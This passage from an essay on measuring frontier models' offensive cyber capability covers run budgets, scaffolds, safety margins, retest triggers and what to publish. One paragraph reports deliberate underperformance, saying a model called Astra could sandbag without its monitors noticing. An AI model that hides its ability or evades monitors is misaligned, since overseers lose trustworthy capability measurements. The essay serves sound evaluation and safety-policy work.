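They can then run every task five times in each of two scaffolds, with a success signal and a cap of 50 million tokens. That makes 600 runs, or about $6,000 at the average cost AISI reported for its own runs. The same runs show the effects of the budget, the retries and the scaffold. Three possible results would lead to different decisions:

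| Result in the better scaffold | Decision |
|---|---|
| 8% of runs succeed, with no new successes after 10 million tokens and few runs ending at the cap | The model may be below the threshold, so a second team should try to raise the score |
| 17% succeed, with 3 points gained in the last doubling | The developer can't claim to be below 20%, and should raise the cap or apply the safeguards |
| 30% succeed | The model is above the threshold, and no further runs are necessary |

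The model may have reached the policy's threshold despite its 8% success rate. The policy applies once a model "can solve" 20% of the tasks, but the developer never defined "can solve". With five runs on each of 60 tasks, 8% is 24 successes. If these came from 12 tasks that the model solved twice each, it solved 20% of the tasks at least once and has reached the threshold. Counting tasks solved at least once is the better reading for targets that an attacker can try repeatedly in private. The developer should have chosen a definition before it saw any results.

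If the score stays low, the evaluators still have to consider whether the model is hiding its ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to underperform deliberately, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Clean transcripts from a model that capable are therefore not enough to rule this out, and the evaluators should also train the model on correct demonstrations and test it again.

### Why a result expires

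The report's conclusion will become outdated even if every number is correct, because the model's score depends on things that keep changing after the test.

Tokens become cheaper. If prices fall by two-thirds, an attacker with a fixed sum can buy three times as many tokens, which is about 1.6 doublings. At 5 percentage points per doubling, the invented model would go from 5% to about 13% with no change to its weights. More efficient successors have a similar effect. According to the Astra card, Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much per success as GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token.

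A report that gives only a score at a spending limit will be outdated after the first price cut. If it also includes the whole capability curve, readers can look up the score at the new budget, up to the cap.

Scaffolds and later checkpoints of the same model also improve, and new tools can matter just as much. A model that was tested offline and later gets web access in a product offers an attacker different capabilities, even if the developer hasn't trained it further.

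The test itself can also become outdated as solutions to its tasks appear online, which usually inflates later scores. Anyone who repeats a test after a year should add new tasks, as OpenAI did with recent browser flaws, and report results for the old and new tasks separately.

### Setting a margin

A developer can allow for some of this by acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the historical accuracy of similar assessments, but doesn't specify a number.

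One way to set the margin is to add up the known sources of error. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model scores 9% against a threshold of 20%, with an upper confidence limit of 12%. The score is still rising by 1 point per doubling, and the developer expects prices to fall by three-quarters before the next test. That would allow two more doublings for the same money, which adds 2 points. The better of two scaffolds beat the other by 4 points, so the developer allows another 4 for a scaffold that nobody has built yet. Adding these 6 points to the upper confidence limit gives 18%, just under the threshold.

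That margin is too small. Adding the improvements together is accurate only if they don't reinforce each other, but a better scaffold can make a larger budget more useful. The figure also leaves out any gains from further training.

A developer's own record may be a better guide. For each earlier model, the developer can compare the score at release with the best score anyone later reached with that model on the same tasks. If the gaps for four models were 3, 5, 6 and 12 points, a margin of 5 would have been too small for two of them. Four models are too few to show reliably how large the gap can get, so the developer should allow at least 12 points. Few developers can do this today, because it requires them to keep retesting old models.

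OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of acting early. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. By 18 August it required its strictest security controls for work involving Astra. It did not conclude that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Had it waited until then, the model would have spent several more weeks under weaker controls. Requiring safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a capability also removes the incentive to test poorly, because a developer can rule out very little with a poor test.

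### When to test again

Under the Code, providers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also update a report when something materially undermines its case for release. Samwald and colleagues' examples include further training, additional tools, more computing power at inference, and serious incidents or near misses. A provider that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

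Six months is a long time in this field, since only a month separated AISI's results for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. For offensive cyber capability, specific triggers are likely to matter more than the calendar. These would be reasonable ones:

- The developer plans to release a new checkpoint, however small the change.
- A price cut or a higher usage limit doubles the number of tokens that the relevant attacker can afford.
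- A new scaffold raises a similar model's score by more than the margin allows for.
- A product gives the model a tool or network permission that it didn't have in the test.
- Someone outside the company gets a higher score from the same model.
- The model does something in use that the report treated as beyond it.

A retest needn't repeat every evaluation. The Code allows lighter evaluations at trigger points, followed by a full assessment if the results are worrying. For a quick check, the most useful tasks are those the model solved once or twice in five runs, since their results are most likely to change. The evaluator shouldn't compare the result with the original average, because these tasks are not typical of the whole set.

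A provider can skip much of the Code's process if a new model is "similarly safe" to an older one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks. If those benchmarks are single-shot or have small budgets, they could easily miss a difference in capability, as single-shot testing largely did for the Gemini models that He and colleagues compared. The Code rules out the exemption when there are other reasonable grounds to expect more risk, but a provider that wants to use it should still run both models as agents, with budgets large enough for any advantage of the newer one to appear.

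Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so the margin at release has to cover every later improvement in scaffolds and training methods, and every fall in prices, for as long as people use the model.

### Cost, delay and dangerous detail

The runs themselves are cheap, even with monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. At that rate, the 600 runs in the example would cost about $7,200 instead of $6,000.

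People and secure environments cost much more. OpenAI writes that its stricter environments required substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But most of that expense comes from having a model that can attack its surroundings, and the developer would need secure environments to train such a model even if it published nothing. Smaller companies have a stronger objection to the cost. The Code lets them give less detail and ask the AI Office for help, and they could use shared ranges from bodies such as AISI instead of each building its own.

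Delay is a more serious objection, because a developer that tests thoroughly may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its environments and monitoring. Runs can go in parallel, so even long ones needn't take more than a few days in total, but repairing scaffolds, reading transcripts and giving a second team time to test all take longer. Testers who run short of time leave out tests, and AISI could not complete its agentic tests of how easily Astra can be monitored.

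Evaluators can save time by building and debugging the whole set-up on an earlier checkpoint, then running it on the release candidate. They can't skip the final run, since the candidate may be more capable. Voluntary standards do little about competitive pressure, and this is the best argument for making at least the main tests compulsory for every frontier developer.

Publishing detail can also help attackers. A full transcript may contain a working exploit, and criminals may find a tuned scaffold useful. Published tasks can end up in training data. Settings and scores carry much less risk, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from a 50-million-token cap or the number of runs per task. In the Astra card, OpenAI withheld the names of the products its model had broken into and the exploits it used, but reported the hours taken, the scaffold and the number of helper agents.

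It is less clear whether a report should name a public scaffold that doubles a model's success rate, because attackers would learn which one to choose. But they could find this out for a few hundred dollars, so the harm is probably small, and defenders and other evaluators need the information too. For a private scaffold or a new training method, the developer can publish the size of the gain and describe the method only in general terms.

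The report can follow the Code, under which the AI Office receives the full text, except for redactions required by national security law, and the public gets a summary without sensitive details. Trajectories and task descriptions belong only in the AI Office's version. The token cap, the number of attempts and the shape of the capability curve can safely go in both.
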